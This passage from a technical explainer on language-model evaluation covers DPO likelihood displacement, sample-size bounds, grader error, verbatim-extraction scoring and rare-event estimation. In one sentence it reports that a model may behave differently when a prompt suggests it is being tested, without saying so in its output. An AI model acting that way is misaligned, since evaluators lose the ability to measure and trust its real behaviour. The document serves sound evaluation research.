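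Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when they kept more. They note that DPO generally succeeds in making models more helpful, so displacement may often be benign when helpfulness is the goal. Displacement is more dangerous where few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where several studies found that DPO tends to lower performance.

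In the refusal experiment, the model itself had written the responses, so training on a model's own text doesn't prevent the problem. The pairs stayed fixed while the model changed. A method that keeps drawing new samples would penalise harmful answers once they began to appear, provided its reward detected them.

### Better ranking, worse writing

DPO doesn't even reliably teach a model to rank the preferred response above the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often models trained on preferences give the preferred response the higher probability. Most scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of them, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored 40% to 42% by total log-probability and 53% to 54% by the average per token. Length explains part of the difference, since preferred responses are usually longer and each extra token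 lowers the total.

The reason is that the preferred response can start out less probable under P₀, gain on its rival during training, and still remain behind it. Let c be the log of how many times more probable the dispreferred response was at the start. The paper proves that the ranking becomes right only when the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69, and with β at 0.1 it must fall to 0.60 for c = 2, to 0.13 for c = 20, and to 0.007 for c = 50. Values of c that large are easy to reach when a response has hundreds of tokens. In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings when the loss on separate data was lowest.

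The researchers also tracked the win rate, with GPT-4 judging 500 of the model's responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling too, so it did not show the decline. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model already had. A developer who stopped training at the highest ranking accuracy would have picked a model that wrote worse than an earlier version.

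### Remedies

One remedy is to add a term for ordinary training on the preferred response to the DPO loss. The term is the response's negative log-probability times a small weight. In the example with two outcomes, a weight of 0.1 raises the starting loss from 0.69 to 0.92. The loss is then 0.96 if both responses become rarer, which is worse than before training, and 0.73 if the preferred response becomes more common. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more.

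However, filtering throws away most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping the difficult pairs and presents MixDPO, which takes each pair's difficulty into account during training. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had higher win rates than two earlier remedies, including the added term. Win rates are based on what the model writes, so they are more useful evidence than a wider margin.

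Other work changes the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other ways of measuring the distance from the starting model that would keep both probabilities from falling to zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability collapses. If the probability of one token in a 100-token response drops from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole response becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the other 99 probabilities stay the same. Adding a term to DPO that limits such drops kept the preferred responses about as probable as they were before training. Whether a collapse does harm depends on what replaces the token, which could be a synonym or a word with the opposite meaning.

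*ACPO* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, puts most of the training pressure on the dispreferred response and holds the preferred one steady. Under standard DPO, the preferred response's reward rose and then declined to about +2, while the dispreferred response's reward fell to −25. The paper treats the decline as displacement, but it may not meet Razin and colleagues' definition. If these rewards are the usual ones in DPO, which compare a response's probability with its starting value, +2 means that the preferred response was still more probable than before training. Most of the margin did, however, come from suppressing the dispreferred response.

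## How should one test what a model reliably produces?

Training can widen a model's margin on a test pair while its writing gets worse, so a developer who cares about the writing has to test it directly. The right test depends on the claim. To show that a model usually writes the right pronoun, a tester has to let it translate freely and check the results. Scoring works better for showing that the model hardly ever writes out a particular page of a copyrighted novel, because a page with a probability of one in a million would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

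### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can tell a right form from a wrong one | Score matched pairs | One pass per text, plus access to the probabilities | The model's usual output may be in neither text |
| The model usually writes the right form | Free generation on many items, with the settings that users get | One generation per item, plus grading | The grader makes mistakes, or the prompts are unlike real ones |
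| The model gets it right every time | Free generation, many times per item | The same, times the number of repeats | A few successes in a row may be luck |
| The model almost never writes a certain text | Compute that text's probability | One pass per text, plus access to the probabilities | Other wordings do the same harm, or the text follows unseen reasoning |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which represents nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. In its *Best Practice*, the network warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. The document covers tests of what models can do, not of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, but most of the advice applies to both.

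The second and third tests should match all the conditions of real use, not only the temperature. Companies that host the same model may store its weights at different precision or allow different input lengths. Output can vary even at temperature 0 because of how the host batches requests. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested, and the network notes that it can do so without mentioning the test in its output.

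### Turning a scoring test into a generation test

A tester can reuse the pairs from a scoring test, as Post and Junczys-Dowmunt did with the pronoun pairs. For test sets that don't mark the tested word, they used a program to compare each reference with its contrastive variant and extract the phrase where the two differ.

Some outputs contain neither the right phrase nor the wrong one. In its advice on testing coding agents, Microsoft (2026) recommends a third verdict, "skipped", for outputs to which a criterion doesn't apply. Suppose 60 out of 100 translations have the right pronoun, 10 have a wrong one and 30 avoid the pronoun. The success rate is 60% if the skipped cases count as failures and 86% if they don't count. It is best to report all three counts, since the skipped cases may be good translations or may leave something out.

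Running each item both freely and with a forced prefix helps locate a fault. If the model fails only in free generation, its own earlier wording is the likely cause, as with the German system that gained 24 points when given the reference's prefix. A model that fails both ways can't make the choice even after good wording. If it fails only after the forced prefix, that prefix may be too unlike its own writing, and a machine-written reference may be a fairer test. Each condition needs several samples, because one success and one failure could be chance.

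If only a few outputs are acceptable, the tester can add up their probabilities instead of sampling. Suppose the tester lists acceptable outputs with a total probability of 0.70 and faulty ones with a total of 0.12. The unlisted outputs share the remaining 0.18, so unmodified sampling gives an acceptable output between 70% and 88% of the time. Listing more outputs narrows this range.

The margin is worth reporting even for a choice between two answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the right answer's probability as the score whenever the model answers in a single token, because this removes sampling noise. If the probabilities for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the average score is two-thirds lower than with one sampled answer per question.

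Miller argues that lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake unless one wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of questions. It answers 67% of them correctly on average at a temperature of 1, but 75% at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the more probable answer.

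### How many samples are enough?

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3 divided by n:

| Attempts, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
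| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that produces 300 samples without a failure may still fail sometimes, but its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed more often would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. If the model translated one sentence 300 times, the limit is for that sentence. If it translated 300 randomly chosen sentences once each, the limit is for the average over such sentences, and the model may still fail every time on a few of them. Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

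A high success rate per attempt can still mean frequent failures for someone who relies on every attempt. At 95% per attempt, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. With a success rate of 75% and three attempts, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%. Pass@k is relevant to a programmer who can run the code and throw away what doesn't work, and pass^k to a company whose customers each see one answer.

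An average can hide this difference. Suppose one agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five. Both have an accuracy of 95%. If each agent attempts the same randomly chosen task ten times, the first has a 60% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 95% chance.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance for testers, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments. Princeton University researchers replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that a single run doesn't establish reliability. They argue that a developer can work on a fixed set of failures but can't do much about failures that move from task to task.

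Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The two agents above have average scores of 0.81 and 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures such as sensitivity to rewording, improved much less than accuracy.

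The Princeton group runs each task five times, which is enough to compare averages over many tasks but gives little information about any one task. A model that succeeds five times out of five could still fail 45% of the time (first row of the table). Few runs also make behaviour look steadier than it is. With five runs, a task the model completes half the time gets an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0.

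For small numbers of runs, *Don’t Pass@𝑘* proposes a Bayesian method that estimates the success rate and gives a range of plausible values. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, five successes out of five give an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, instead of 100%. It can also handle more than two kinds of outcome, such as refusals and formatting errors.

### Mistakes in grading

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. Word matching is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it has the weaknesses already seen in the pronoun tests. A language model used as a grader can handle varied wording, but its grades can change from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders.

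When failures are rare, even a good judge can flag more good outputs than failures. Suppose a model fails in 1% of 10,000 outputs, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the good outputs. It then flags 90 failures and 198 good outputs, so the apparent failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. A person should therefore read every flagged output, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the rest to see how many failures the judge misses. Missed failures also weaken the conclusion when nothing is flagged. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, 300 outputs without a flag put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

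A reference answer helps the judge a great deal. On the mathematics problems described earlier, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the checking program rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when Chandak and colleagues gave it the reference. They add that checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. If the task is to draw any graph that contains a loop, for example, it is simpler to look for the loop than to compare the drawing with someone else's.

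Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Anthropic reports that when a current model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken. For example, some tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grading program checked only one location. The Princeton University researchers say such errors distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent's predictability scores improved.

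### Scoring a rare output

Sampling works badly for rare outputs. If a kind of output has a probability far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no example of it, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out. Those samples then can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. Scoring computes the probability of one particular text in a single pass. Small probabilities matter when many people use a model. If a billion users give the same prompt, a response with a probability of one in a million will appear about a thousand times.

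The most developed use of likelihood scoring is to measure whether a model will reproduce its training text. For example, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and scored the words that follow it in the book. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would write it about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding would have missed this, because its output differed slightly from the book.

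The 0.1431 still understates the risk. A copy with a changed comma would matter just as much to a copyright holder, and each such copy has its own probability. Scoring them all is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search to find the versions that matter:

1. Run a beam search with a width of 20 from the prompt. Compute all probabilities with the sampler's own settings, in this case a cut-off that keeps the 40 most probable tokens at each step.
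2. At the last token, keep all 20 × 40 = 800 continuations instead of cutting them back to 20.
3. Discard every continuation that is more than five edits away from the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.
4. Add up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum is a lower bound on the chance of a near copy, because the continuations are all different, their probabilities are exact, and any near copy the search missed could only raise the total. For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

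Beam search suits this test because the researchers want outputs that are nearly alike, though it is poor at finding varied ones. They also show why it rarely misses an important copy. For a 50-token text to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's most likely token. Such a text ranks near the top at almost every step, so beam search will probably keep it.

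The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. Sampling requires about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably.

With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages had a probability below the researchers' threshold of 0.001 when only exact copies counted, but above it when near copies counted too. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because the sampler's cut-off removed a token in it. One differed from the original only in the spacing around a dash, and its near copies had a total probability of 0.777, but a test of the exact string would have shown no risk.

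### A memorised text that nobody will see

Scoring can also reveal text that a model has memorised but will never write in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to score overlapping passages of *The Da Vinci Code* and of a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. After removing quotations from older sources, they used the newer book's highest-scoring passage as the threshold for memorisation, since the model can't have memorised that passage.

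Passages above the probability threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the threshold was only about 10⁻²¹. A passage with that probability would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, one could expect exact passages covering 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% including near copies.

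Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractable only if its score is too high for unmemorised text and it has a realistic chance of appearing in the model's output. A tester can check the second condition by calculating the chance that the text appears at least once in n attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability of appearing in a single attempt.

The comparison with unseen text is especially important for short passages. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia articles for ten tokens, it matched articles from after its training period about a quarter as often as articles it had trained on. The matches with the newer articles can't come from memory, so a model can produce short passages word for word just because they are predictable.

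### Failures that can take many forms

Scoring works if the tester can write down the text to look for, but an agent can delete a database through too many different series of commands to list. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of such events by importance sampling. They alter the model's weights so that the event becomes common, sample from the altered copy, and weight each sample that contains the event by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights over all samples, counting 0 for those without the event, estimates the event's probability under the original model.

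The altered copy may favour one form of the event and rarely produce another, which can make the estimate too low. Suppose the event has two forms, with original probabilities of one in ten million and nine in ten million. If the copy produces the first form half the time and practically never produces the second, each sample of the first form has a weight of 0.0000002. The estimate is then about one in ten million, a tenth of the true value, and one cannot detect the error from the samples. To limit this problem, Yang and colleagues penalise the copy during training for moving too far from the original.

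They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2. In one set of events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, on average 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in two million.

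### Answers that follow reasoning

A reasoning model's final answer is hard to score even if it is a single word. The model first writes a chain of reasoning, and it could reach the same answer through many different chains. The answer's probability is therefore a sum over all of them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues calculate that this allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

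Scoring the answer straight after the question gives the wrong probability because it leaves out the model's reasoning. Scoring it after a single chain of reasoning is also wrong, because that gives the answer's probability for that chain only. Suppose 70% of a model's chains lead to a correct calculation, after which the right answer has a probability of 0.99, and the other 30% contain a slip, after which it has a probability of 0.02. The overall probability that the model gives the right answer is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but a tester who scores one chain will get either 0.99 or 0.02.

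The practical solution is to sample many chains and average the results, which takes about as much work as ordinary free generation. Miller recommends several samples per question whenever the answer depends on reasoning. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, two samples per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Further samples help less and less because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

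Averaging doesn't help with rare answers. If one chain in a million leads to a harmful answer, a thousand samples have only a 0.1% chance of including such a chain, and scoring can't find the answer without the chain. Importance sampling from an altered copy of the model could in principle make these chains common enough to study. But Yang and colleagues tested it on small models, and they expect small mismatches between the copy and the original to add up over long outputs.
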